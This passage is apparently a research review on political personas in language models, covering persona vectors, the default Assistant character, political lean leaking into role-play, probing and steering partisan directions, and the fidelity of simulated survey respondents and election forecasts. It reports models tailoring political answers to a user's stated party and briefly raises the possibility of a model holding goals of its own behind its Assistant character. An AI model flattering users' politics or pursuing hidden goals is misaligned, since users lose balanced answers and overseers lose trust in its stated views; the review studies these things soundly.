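v = (average with the trait) − (average without it).

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this difference, called a persona vector, as a tool for monitoring or adjusting a trait. Adding the vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Marks and colleagues recount that Chen and colleagues found vectors for traits such as sycophancy in 2025, and that both prompts and training changed how strongly those vectors were present. A temporary role and a lasting change of character therefore seem to share some internal mechanisms.

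In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to compare a model's default character with the roles it can play. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role and looked for the directions along which the roles differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from theatrical or fantastical characters to roles like reviewer and consultant. The default character was near one end of this direction, only 3 per cent of the way from one extreme role to the other. Along the next nine directions, it was well inside the range of the roles.

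None of the 275 roles was included to test politics, but "zealot" was among the roles least similar to the default in both Gemma and Llama. A hardline political persona may therefore require a model to depart from its usual character as well as its usual opinions. The models took on other roles more fully when the researchers pushed activations away from the Assistant.

A defender of role-play all the way down can use the same results to argue that the default Assistant is just the role the model has been trained most to play. Lu and colleagues also ran the Gemma replies through its base model and found nearly the same directions, so training seems to have picked a location among characters that already existed. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, made the models drift away from the Assistant, and the paper concludes that training "only loosely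 tethers" them to it.

A role can arguably be a disposition if the model returns to it when nobody assigns another, particularly if it also affects text in other voices. Marks and colleagues tested this by having models continue a message in which a user was about to flip a coin to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the result that led to the harmless task 88 per cent of the time and the other result 1 per cent. Its base model typically gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences therefore appear to have influenced what the finished model wrote in the user's voice.

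Marks and colleagues call one possible explanation "persona leakage", in which training makes the Assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes. They also consider a model with goals of its own behind the character, and a model that has learned to write stories that turn out well for the Assistant. They don't think their evidence settles the matter, and a preference about tasks is different from a view on taxation. But if leakage occurs, a model's default political lean should show up in the roles it plays, most clearly where the role description gives little detail.

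### How the default leaks into roles

PersonaHub's personas cluster in the libertarian left, which fits that prediction. But the models could also represent athletics coaches and fuel brokers as holding such views, so the clustering is suggestive but not decisive.

Debates are a better test because the participants start with clear positions. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had language models write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats with opposed positions on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. The same models then played these people in debates. A third participant, told only "You are an American", represented the model's default position. Before the debate and after each round, the participants rated the seriousness of the problem under debate from 0 to 10. The researchers kept these ratings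 out of the conversation so they couldn't influence later replies.

The default participant's ratings hardly changed, while both partisans' ratings moved towards them. On three of the four topics, the default participant was closer to the Democrat, and the Republican's ratings moved much more than the Democrat's. On illegal immigration, the default participant had no strong lean, and the partisans moved towards a middle position. The partisans also drifted when the researchers left the default participant out, so they weren't simply deferring to it.

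Republicans also drifted when they talked only to other Republicans, so politeness between opponents can't be the whole explanation. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with a study of Labour and Conservative supporters in England, whose views became more polarised in like-minded groups. The comparison is suggestive, but a participant who starts near the end of a ten-point scale has little room to become more extreme. Democrats talking to other Democrats also moderated, so a general pull towards the middle, rather than the model's politics, could explain the same-party results.

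A further experiment addresses that objection by changing the model instead of the personas. The team had Mistral 7B answer 100 broad political questions as a Republican, 20 times each, and trained the model on the 2,000 answers. They then reran the debates with the original life stories. All three participants, including the Democrat, rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious than before. Training on Democratic answers had the opposite effect.

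This is the best evidence that something outside the persona affects what a persona says. It does not quite isolate the model's default, because 2,000 Republican answers might also change how the model represents partisan speech. The models in these debates date from 2023, so the size of the drift may differ in current models.

Two later studies found similar results. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), the Republican participant moved towards the neutral participant's position, while the Democrat and the neutral participant stayed fairly stable. The researchers attribute part of the change to the make-up of the group, which also affects people. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) used personas of real politicians. The models showed a centre-left bias both in predicting votes and in how well they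 kept to a politician's position after reading altered debates. They followed personas more closely when they wrote an open answer before choosing an option, so how much of a model's own bias shows in the role-play may depend partly on the answer format.

In these debates, models moved back towards their default character, whereas the work on the Assistant axis found that long conversations moved models away from it. These findings can both be true if models don't reliably stay in either their default character or an assigned role, and the direction of drift depends on where the conversation starts and what it is about.

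### How the default depends on who is asking

A default stance that leaks into a model's roles can be an adjustment to the questioner rather than the model's real position. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, by Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel, tested this in April 2026 on six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It kept the questions and options the same and changed only a sentence about the person asking, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

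The researchers compared the models' answers to 500 partisan survey questions with those of real Democrats and Republicans. When the person asking gave no introduction, each model was closer to the Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. That share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent when the person was introduced as a conservative Republican, but rose only to between 85 and 93 per cent for a progressive Democrat. By the study's main measure of distance, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

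One explanation for the models' lean is that they already expected a left-wing audience. For 30 of the most partisan questions, the researchers asked each model which answer the questioner wanted to hear, then asked for its own. The models named the Democratic answer as the one wanted 75 per cent of the time when the questioner had no introduction, 87 per cent when introduced as a progressive Democrat and 19 per cent when introduced as a conservative Republican. However, a model that favours the Democratic answer might also assume that other people want it, in which case the lean would cause the expectation.

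Törnberg and Schimmel also consider whether the introductions work as instructions to give conservative or progressive answers. They argue that obedience can't be the only cause, because the models that leaned furthest left also shifted the most to the right (a correlation of 0.80), whereas models with firm views should have shifted less. This argument is weak because if all six models obeyed and ended up in roughly the same conservative position, those that started furthest left would have to shift the most. With only six models, the correlation also falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

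A smaller check in the same study is evidence against the idea that the models lean left only because they expect an academic audience. The researchers introduced the questioner as an ordinary American, a retiree filling in a survey, or a student doing homework. The ordinary American and the retiree shifted answers to the right by about 0.03, and the student by almost nothing, compared with a shift of 0.47 for the conservative Republican. If the models leaned left mainly because they expected a professor, the retiree should have made a bigger difference. One sentence of context can overturn the default, but it persisted with every questioner the researchers tried whose politics were not stated.

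Real users rarely introduce themselves by party, and the effect seems much smaller in ordinary use. Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 American ChatGPT users just before the midterm elections for *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Software on each user's computer sent the same election questions through their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two other language models rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), with no indication of which answers had used memory.

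ChatGPT's answers vary anyway, so the researchers repeated the questions and compared the difference between answers with and without memory to the difference between two answers under the same setting. Memory added about 0.1 points to the difference on the seven-point scale. On average, it moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright. These figures come from a preliminary analysis.

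The Princeton result is consistent with the much larger shifts in the April experiment, because in the Princeton study ChatGPT had to rely on its memory, which may have contained nothing political, and most of the questions asked for information instead of the model's view. Together the two studies suggest that a chatbot adapts its political answers to the user, and does so more strongly when the user states a party than when the system has to infer it. Even with memory off, the system may still have the user's name and approximate location.

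### Steerability or sycophancy

A model whose answers change with the user may be flattering the user or playing a role. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate the two by testing six commercial models on 418 statements from German voting-advice questionnaires. In one version of the prompt, the user claimed to be a leading politician ("I am..."), and in the other, the model was told to be that politician ("You are..."). The researchers expected "I am" prompts to shift the model only partly from its default position and "You are" prompts to shift it fully.

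The two versions gave similar results. When the user claimed to be Friedrich Merz, then a leader of the centre-right CDU-CSU in parliament, agreement with that party rose by 8.7 percentage points and agreement with parties to its left fell, though part of the default lean remained. In the published version, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) conclude that such shifts reflect steerability through personas, not sycophancy.

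They argue partly from the definition of sycophancy, which usually means agreeing with users even when the users are wrong. Whether air travel should be taxed more has no objectively correct answer, so a model that takes account of who is speaking could be personalising its reply, as a good adviser might. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner and colleagues, 2025) adds that researchers measure sycophancy in five different ways and don't check whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic.

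The experiment supports the conclusion less well than the definitions do. Similar shifts under "I am" and "You are" could mean that both prompts assign a role, but two different mechanisms could also produce shifts of similar size. A model given "I am Friedrich Merz" and a questionnaire may interpret the prompt as a request for help filling it in, or may simply agree with the user. Asking the model for its own view, and stating that the user doesn't want agreement, would distinguish these explanations better. Bućan and colleagues point out that a model can also match a party's answers by recalling the party's platform. In that case the shift measures knowledge of German politics as well as the tendency to follow a persona.

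A model's answer when it plays Merz, or when it talks to Merz, is poor evidence of what it would say to anyone else. This is true whether we call the model obliging or flattering. The choice of word matters more for product design than for inferring the model's own views from the roles it plays.

### Political directions inside the model

Looking inside the model might seem to avoid these problems, since activations aren't addressed to anyone. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, searched for party politics in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. The model processes text in 32 successive layers, and at each one it represents the text so far as a list of 4,096 numbers, h. Tam trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to find a direction w such that the score

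s = w · h

is high for Republican tweets and low for Democratic ones.

The probe did little better than chance in the earliest layers and very well from about the fourteenth. At layer 18 it reached an AUC of 0.945, meaning that, given a random Republican tweet and a random Democratic one, it would score the Republican tweet higher 94.5 per cent of the time. Subtracting the average Democratic activation from the average Republican one, much as researchers do to find persona vectors, gave an AUC of only 0.715. Party politics therefore seems to have a more complicated structure in the activations than a single difference between averages can capture.

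Tam then moved the activations along w while the model was writing. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", the model wrote about comprehensive insurance for every American when pushed left. When pushed right, it wrote "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the phrase to a Republican congressman, apparently without a real source. Other pushes changed the style more than the position. For instance, the model argued against repealing Obamacare when pushed in either direction. The pushes also affected its advice on where to live, with Portland and Seattle on one side and Tulsa and Omaha on the other, but not its advice on cars.

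This work follows a 2025 study by Kim, Evans and Schein, who also found political ideology as a linear direction in models' activations. Bućan and colleagues compare it to a dial that researchers can tune, which helps show why a model can represent an ideology without endorsing it. A model has to represent the difference between Republicans and Democrats to predict the next word in their tweets. Tam's probe was trained on other people's tweets, so a high AUC shows that the model can recognize an author's party. A regular reader of political journalism can do the same without joining either party.

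The steering results also show that the model uses this direction when it writes, and doesn't just store it. But the model can be steered left or right, so these results don't show where it normally sits. If a push to the right revealed a hidden conservative disposition, the same model would also have a hidden progressive one, since it can be pushed left too.

Removing the direction should have helped with that question. If w is a unit vector, replacing h with

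h − (w · h)w

sets the partisan score to zero at that layer. If the default lean were located there, the answers should have become neutral. Some did, including a plain biographical sentence about Bernie Sanders. But the model still opposed repealing Obamacare, and it now called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care". Tam suggests that the lean may be spread across the model's weights, that party politics may need more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what the edit removed.

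Tam also argues that the direction explains how models tailor answers to a user's politics. This is plausible, but the experiments used tweets and direct edits to the activations and did not vary the user. A direct test would record the score s while the model answers the same question for a conservative, a progressive and a user with no stated politics.

The same measurement could help show whether the model's default persona has a political leaning. Lu and colleagues located the Assistant by comparing its activations with those of hundreds of roles, and a researcher could repeat this with matched left-wing and right-wing roles. If the default were consistently closer to the left-wing roles, regardless of who was asking or how the question was worded, that would be much better evidence of a political disposition than anything the model said while playing a Marxist.

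## How political personas compare with real people who hold those views

Pollsters need simulated respondents whose answers resemble real people's, and testing the resemblance takes many people, many personas and more than one measurement.

### Four tests of a match

Simulated answers should match real ones in their average, their spread within each group, the links between opinions, and the differences between groups. If half the public supports a tax, about half the personas should too. Simulated conservatives should disagree with one another as much as real conservatives do. A persona's view on taxes should predict its view on spanking about as well as a real person's does. Left-wing and right-wing personas should differ as much as left-wing and right-wing people do.

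Suppose that a population has equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing voters. Higher taxes on the rich have the support of 70 per cent of the left and 30 per cent of the right. The same percentages oppose spanking, and within each group the two opinions are unrelated. This table compares these voters with three invented sets of personas. The percentages are for the tax, and those for opposing spanking are identical:

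| | Everyone | Left | Right | Correlation between the two opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real voters | 50% | 70% | 30% | 0.16 |
| Party-line personas | 50% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Package-deal personas | 50% | 70% | 30% | 1.00 |
| Coin-flip personas | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.00 |

A researcher who compared only the overall averages would accept all three sets. The party-line personas never disagree with their own side, so the gap between their groups is 100 points instead of 40. The coin-flip personas have no political differences. The package-deal personas are the hardest to catch because the percentages for every group are correct on every question. The researcher would have to look at two questions together to see that each persona either supports the tax and opposes spanking or does the reverse.

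A score on any of these tests also needs a benchmark. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, uses two. The upper benchmark is how closely two samples of real people match each other, since they never match perfectly. The lower one is a Gaussian copula, a simple statistical program that copies how often people gave each answer and how their answers were correlated. A language model that can't beat this program on those measures adds nothing to the human data the program was built from.

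### The first simulated samples

Pollsters have a practical reason to want simulated respondents. According to Harvard's Ash Center, 36 per cent of the people Pew Research called in 1997 agreed to talk, but only 6 per cent did by 2018. Using a model avoids this problem and costs far less than hiring an interviewer.

Lisa Argyle and colleagues made the idea popular in 2023 by describing thousands of real respondents from the American National Election Studies to GPT-3 and having it predict how each one voted. *AI-generated survey data*, an online review, reports a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 between the predicted and real votes, but notes that the method failed for independents. That exception matters because party loyalty is the easiest way to predict a person's vote, and pollsters most need help with independents.

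Shibani Santurkar and colleagues reported less encouraging results in the same year. They compared GPT-3 and related instruction-tuned models with Pew surveys and found that every subgroup of Americans represented the public better than any of the models did. Further training on people's ratings made the match worse. According to *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, a later report by the survey company Verasight, Santurkar's team also found that describing people to a model worked much better for majority groups, especially white Americans, than for others.

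Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) brought the problem of spread to prominence in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*. They had ChatGPT adopt personas and rate its feelings towards social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the real survey, but the ratings varied far less. The team also used these answers to estimate how people's characteristics relate to their feelings, which is what many social scientists use surveys for. According to *AI-generated survey data*, 48 per cent of these estimates were wrong, and some pointed in the opposite direction from the human ones. The same prompt also gave different results over three months, so another team might not have been able to reproduce the findings.

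### Too typical to be a person

Newer models have not solved these problems. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested for the Pew Research Center whether simulated respondents could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. They concluded that the simulations estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Smith (2026) reports from the same project, in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. These errors were in the same direction as those of the party-line personas.

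The errors for Republicans fit most models' left-wing default. The errors for Black adults are harder to explain that way, since most Black Americans vote for the Democrats. Stereotyping could explain both. In an earlier overview of the field, the Pew Research Center listed group stereotypes, weaker representation of Republican views and too little disagreement as separate findings.

Nearly universal answers can also result from how a program selects a model's answers. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 60 per cent for a certain kind of person. If the program always records the most probable answer, all personas of that kind will give it, rather than about 60 per cent of them. Compass studies that set the temperature to zero select answers this way.

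Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, looked more closely at how close simulated answers come to real ones. They took 14,000 respondents from 28 countries in the European Social Survey and built one persona from each. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as these personas, and the researchers compared the answers with those of the real people:

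| | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation that the profile accounts for (1 = all human variation) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Correlation with the typical human answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's own answer | n/a | 0.28 | 0.26 |

A profile accounts for about a fifth of the variation in people's answers. In the models, it accounted for two to three times as much, which Suchecki and Florès call over-determination. The models answered roughly as the typical person with a given profile would, and their answers were closer to typical than those of real people with that profile.

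The models stay near the average for a profile, while real people have quirks of their own. This makes the models look better on one measure than a real person would. If a profile accounts for 19 per cent of the variation, the answers of two people who share it should correlate at about 0.19. Gemini's answers correlated with the matched person's at 0.28, so the model is a better guide to someone's opinions than a stranger with the same profile. However, a pollster who wants a realistic sample needs people's quirks as well.

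Repeating the question doesn't reproduce the differences between real people that their profiles don't explain. When the researchers generated answers again for the same personas, the variation between runs was only 12 per cent of that human variation.

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested two open models on American data from the World Values Survey, with more than 70,000 combinations of respondent and question. Adding detailed personas did not clearly improve the overall match between the models' answers and those of real respondents, and in many cases made it significantly worse. Results for most questions hardly changed, and much of the distortion came from a few questions and underrepresented groups.

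### Opinions that fit together too well

Political scientists use the word "constraint" for the links between a person's opinions. Philip Converse argued in 1964 that these links are weak in most citizens, who form their opinions issue by issue. Unless someone follows politics closely, their view on climate policy is little help in guessing their view on health care for veterans.

One way to measure constraint is with principal component analysis. It starts from the correlations between every pair of questions and finds the weighted sum of answers that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. This sum is the first principal component. If there are k questions on a common scale and the first component has a variance of λ₁, its share of the total variation is λ₁ / k. In the simple case where every pair of questions has the same positive correlation, r, the share is

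λ₁ / k = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

With 52 questions, a correlation of 0.1 gives a share of about 12 per cent, and a correlation of 0.3 gives about 31 per cent. The higher the share, the better a single left–right score predicts all of a person's opinions.

*Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) used this measure to compare 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. The models answered 52 attitude questions as personas with demographic traits. A second measure of constraint used the determinant of the table of correlations, which is 1 if the answers are unrelated and 0 if some answer follows exactly from the others. The personas had substantially higher constraint than people.

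Barrie and Cerina then controlled for demographic traits, in effect comparing each person or persona with similar ones. This reduced constraint far more in the models than in people, so a large part of the personas' consistency came from the traits in their descriptions. The models also overemphasised the strongest dimension of human opinion and lacked the secondary patterns, such as those that might separate two people who are equally conservative overall.

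Suchecki and Florès found a similar loss in Europe with a different measure, the participation ratio. It takes the variances of all the principal components, λ₁ to λₖ, and calculates

(λ₁ + … + λₖ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₖ²).

The result is 15 for 15 unrelated questions and 1 if one dimension explains everything. People scored 9.7, Gemini 5.0 and GPT-5-mini 5.3.

Bang and colleagues measured constraint in three models from 2026. Their basic personas had the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents. One survey asked about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. These are the simulated results for that survey as multiples of the human ones, so 1 would be a perfect match:

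| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable model, was the least like real people on every measure. This may be partly because it answered all of a persona's questions in one reply and could make its answers consistent. Even so, these results don't suggest that better models alone will fix the problem. The survey's respondents were online workers rather than a random sample of Americans, but the two open models also showed too much constraint on the General Social Survey, which uses a random sample.

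Excess constraint would distort a two-axis map in two ways. It would make personas look more extreme, because a compass score adds up many answers. If n equally weighted answers each have variance σ², and r is the correlation between each pair once all of them point in the same political direction, the variance of their sum is

nσ²(1 + (n − 1)r).

Eighteen statements count towards the economic score. Raising r, the average correlation between answers to these statements, from 0.1 to 0.3 would spread the personas' scores about 50 per cent more widely, even if the percentage agreeing with each statement stayed accurate. Many personas with strongly correlated opinions would therefore score near the edges of the map and look like extremists, even though they differ from ordinary voters only in how consistently their opinions line up.

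It would also make the second axis less useful. If one dimension explains most of the differences between personas, their economic and social scores will rise and fall together, and most personas will lie near the diagonal from the libertarian left to the authoritarian right. The other two quadrants would then contain few personas, many of which could be there because of accidents of the prompt. All seven models gave Bućan and colleagues' right-wing authoritarian persona traditional morals that its description didn't mention, which shows how a model can add such a link.

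PersonaHub's personas may not have this problem to the same degree, because their descriptions usually contain no party or ideology and the model answers each statement separately. Adding a label such as "right leaning authoritarian" makes them much more like the personas in Bang and colleagues' experiment. Anyone can calculate the correlation between the two axes from the answers that Bernardelle and colleagues released, but showing that it is too high would require a sample of people who had answered the same 62 statements.

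### Where simulated samples do well

Simulated respondents have produced some good results, mostly with personas built on much more information than a compass position. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes two projects that made "digital twins", personas that each represent one real person. The first used interviews with more than 1,000 people, and its twins reached 85 per cent relative accuracy on the General Social Survey. Relative accuracy is a twin's accuracy divided by the rate at which people reproduce their own earlier answers. The second project used over 500 answers from each of more than 2,000 people. Its twins correctly predicted those people's answers to new questions 72 per cent of the time, or 88 per cent in relative terms, which implies that people reproduced their own earlier answers about 82 per cent of the time.

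These figures are impressive, but much of a twin's score can come from giving the most common answer. The second set of twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects the researchers tested. Suchecki and Florès cite a later collection of 19 studies with detailed twins, in which the twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the individuals' own answers.

The same caution applies to *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026), which asked GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to choose between pairs of life stories. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. As with the European profiles, we would expect this result from a model that gives typical answers. It makes the model useful for estimating typical preferences, but not for measuring how much people differ.

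Simulations do best on political questions that already have plenty of polls. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, describes a simulation that came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Newer models and combinations of models didn't help. The researchers work with Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in this result. Still, the pattern makes sense, since a model's training data can include many articles about Trump's approval and none about a question that nobody has asked before.

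Calibrating personas on human data can correct some errors. If 40 per cent of people but 60 per cent of personas support a policy, a program can shift the personas' answers until the totals agree. Bang and colleagues did this for every question in the survey described above, but the links between unrelated issues were still 1.54 times too strong in Qwen and 2.43 times too strong in Gemma. Calibrating Democrats, independents and Republicans separately also corrected the gap between the parties, but the personas' opinions still combined in too few ways.

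The team got better results by also changing the personas. Without using any individual's survey answers, a program randomly assigned each persona a level of political engagement and a set of priorities among six values. It also gave less engaged personas random but stable departures from their party's position on particular issues, such as being more liberal than other Republicans on the climate. In Qwen, the links between unrelated issues fell to 1.10 times the human level, and the personas were almost as consistent as people when asked twice. The overall error in the correlations was 1.68, compared with 1.10 between two human samples and at least 2.24 for ordinary personas with similarly consistent answers. GPT-6.1-Sol improved only partially.

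This is good evidence that excess constraint is partly a correctable flaw in the persona descriptions. But calibrating the personas requires a human survey with the same questions, so they can't replace that survey. They are more useful for studying how the opinions measured in the survey might combine, or for trying out new wordings before another survey. Suchecki and Florès recommend similar uses, including pretesting questionnaires and comparing broad groups, and advise against using personas to study individuals or differences within a group.

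### The 2026 midterm elections

Elections are a stricter test because the result doesn't exist when the model answers. For 14 competitive Senate races, Verasight drew 1,000 personas per state from a table of 21 million combinations of personal characteristics. The company had adjusted the table to fit the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party support. GPT-6-sol then gave a probability for each persona's vote. Verasight fixed the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with preliminary results:

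| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error towards the Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners predicted | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is a root-mean-square, which gives extra weight to large misses. Much of the difference comes from the shared error towards the Republicans. Subtracting that average error from every race would leave errors of about 6.0 points for the simulation and 5.2 for the polls. The polls would still be better, but 14 races are too few to say by how much. A forecast that used the same table without a language model would also help, because the 2024 results already contain a lot of information about how each state votes.

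Most demographic differences among Verasight's simulated voters were in the right direction but too small, whereas the Pew project found exaggerated differences. This is possibly because Verasight used the model's probabilities, so a persona with a 60 per cent chance of voting Democratic counts as 0.6 of a vote rather than a full one. Verasight's largest errors were among young people, independents and those who hadn't voted in 2024. GPT-3 was also inaccurate for independents in Argyle and colleagues' study.

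A university project, *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026), described its voters in much more detail. It gave personas biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, news to read. The personas then followed a series of steps modelled on how people answer surveys, and the researchers weighted the answers to estimate the national vote for the House of Representatives. They estimated a Democratic lead of 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

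Jonaitis and colleagues point out that the added detail moved the answers towards the Democrats, as the polls would suggest. But this brought the estimate closer to the polls only if the simpler personas had put the Republicans ahead by more than 1.3 points. The polls may also have been wrong. If they underestimated the Democrats by 3.8 points, as in Verasight's Senate races, the simulated margin would still be about 6 points too large. The article compares the forecast with polls rather than the final vote, so it doesn't establish how accurate the forecast was.

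The two projects erred in opposite directions, so a model's left-wing default doesn't determine which party a simulated poll will favour. Choices such as the mix of personas and the news they read may matter at least as much.

### No population of corner personas

Pollsters can compare simulated Republicans with real ones, but they have no real group to compare with the personas that Civelli and colleagues took from the corners of the compass, because no survey company could recruit a sample of "the top 100 in the authoritarian right".

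Selecting personas from the edges of the compass also puts these studies where simulation is weakest. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, says in an interview in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) that language models imitate average behaviour well but are not very good at outliers. His team's guidelines for political parties depend on the purpose of a simulation, how closely the personas resemble real people, and the risk of the decision, which is low for brainstorming a message but high for choosing a coalition partner.

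A researcher could create a human comparison group by giving the compass test to a random sample of people and applying the same selection rule to their answers. All four tests would then be possible. But PersonaHub's personas aren't a sample of any country's population, so differences between the two groups might come from who was available to select as well as from how the model played the personas.

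Bernardelle and colleagues call their personas a stress test, so their results on political labels describe the models and would hold even if no real authoritarian answered that way. Comparisons between models that play the same personas also do not depend on how real people answer, and neither does Civelli and colleagues' finding that larger models flagged more attacks on a persona's own side.

Claims about people are harder to defend. The Spanish study by Yeste and colleagues came closest to checking such a claim, but matching the order in which survey respondents rank three leaders is a weak test of differences between groups and doesn't measure the variation within them.

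The disclaimer also doesn't help someone who uses personas to collect varied labels. In many surveys, models understate disagreement within groups, so two people with similar politics might well agree on fewer labels than two personas from the same quadrant. A dataset labelled by personas could therefore hide disagreement about how to label a text.

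## Which features of a description produce stereotypes

Simulated respondents tend to differ too much between political groups and too little within them. The model causes part of this and the description causes part, since the same model can produce a cartoonish conservative from one prompt and a fairly ordinary one from another. Researchers have varied the group label, the combination of views, the partisan statements and the amount of background detail to find out which matter.

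### Measuring caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, define a caricature as a simulation that differs recognisably from a default one (individuation) and exaggerates the features that set the group apart. Individuation alone isn't a fault, because it can reflect a real difference of opinion, as when a simulated conservative opposes a tax rise. But a simulated conservative who answers a question about guitar music by praising traditional values is a caricature.

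Scoring a conservative persona on health begins with GPT-4 writing 100 forum comments about health as "a conservative person", 100 about health as "a person", and 100 as a conservative person with no topic. A program converts each comment into a vector that represents its meaning. A classifier then predicts which of the health comments were written as "a conservative person" and which as "a person". Its accuracy is the individuation score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

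For exaggeration, the researchers find the words that distinguish the conservative's topicless comments from the default person's comments on health. These words define an axis from the topic to the persona. If c is the average similarity of a set of comments to the persona end of this axis, then

exaggeration = (c₁ − c₀) / (c₂ − c₀),

where c₁ is for the conservative on health, c₀ for the default person on health and c₂ for the conservative with no topic. A score of 0 means that the conservative discusses health as anyone would, and 1 means that the topic might as well not have been in the prompt.

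Of 15 personas, the conservative was among the five most exaggerated in both forum comments and interview answers, along with the Hispanic, Middle Eastern and non-binary personas. In a test with tweets, Republicans scored higher for exaggeration than Democrats. Broad topics such as health produced the most exaggeration. Specific questions produced much less, probably because they give the model something to write about besides the persona.

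These results are for the 2023 version of GPT-4. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulations with many agents, includes the test as a standard task but ran it on the older GPT-3.5, so it doesn't help show whether newer models caricature less. The method also compares a model's text only with other text from the same model, so a high score doesn't prove that real conservatives talk about politics less. It can also miss stereotypes. Women had low exaggeration scores, even though the "woman" persona, given no topic, wrote about her new vacuum cleaner. The method needs free text, so it can't score the one-word answers that place a persona on the compass.

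### What a group label adds

Many stereotypes start from a real difference and enlarge it. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models to place the Democratic and Republican parties on ten issues from the American National Election Studies. They compared the answers with the positions that each party's supporters gave for themselves. If D and R are the supporters' average positions, the model's placement of the Republicans is

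R + γ(R − D).

A γ of 0 is accurate, and a positive γ exaggerates a real difference. Suppose Democrats average 3 and Republicans 5 on a seven-point scale. When people guessed the parties' positions, their average γ was 0.44, which would put the Republicans at 5.9. GPT-4's was 0.89, which would put them at 6.8. All six models averaged higher than people, up to 1.66, although the values varied widely between issues. Some of this apparent exaggeration may be accurate, since a party can take more extreme positions than its supporters do. But people answered the same question about the parties, so this doesn't easily explain why the models exaggerated more than people did.

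Jeoung and colleagues borrow their explanation from psychology, where experiments show that people judge a group by its most distinctive traits, even when few members have them. About 10 per cent of people of Irish descent have red hair, compared with under 2 per cent of people worldwide, so the trait comes to mind easily even though most people of Irish descent don't have it. A political label such as "authoritarian" could similarly lead a model to produce the opinions that best distinguish authoritarians from everyone else, instead of the ones that most authoritarians hold.

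Labels can also make a model answer as outsiders imagine a group, rather than as its members would. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people, using 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. For several personas, the models' answers were closer to the imitations than to those of real members. On the question of what life is like for the group, this held for the White persona in 23 of 24 comparisons and for the persona with impaired vision in 18. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer mentioned not being able to fully see images of crowds at the border.

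Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text, which rarely identifies its authors' social groups, so a passage that explicitly mentions a group may well come from someone outside it. They didn't test political identities, but the explanation fits some of the compass's labels. Many people call themselves conservatives or socialists, while people mostly use "authoritarian" to describe others. A model that plays "a right leaning authoritarian" may therefore rely heavily on what critics have written.

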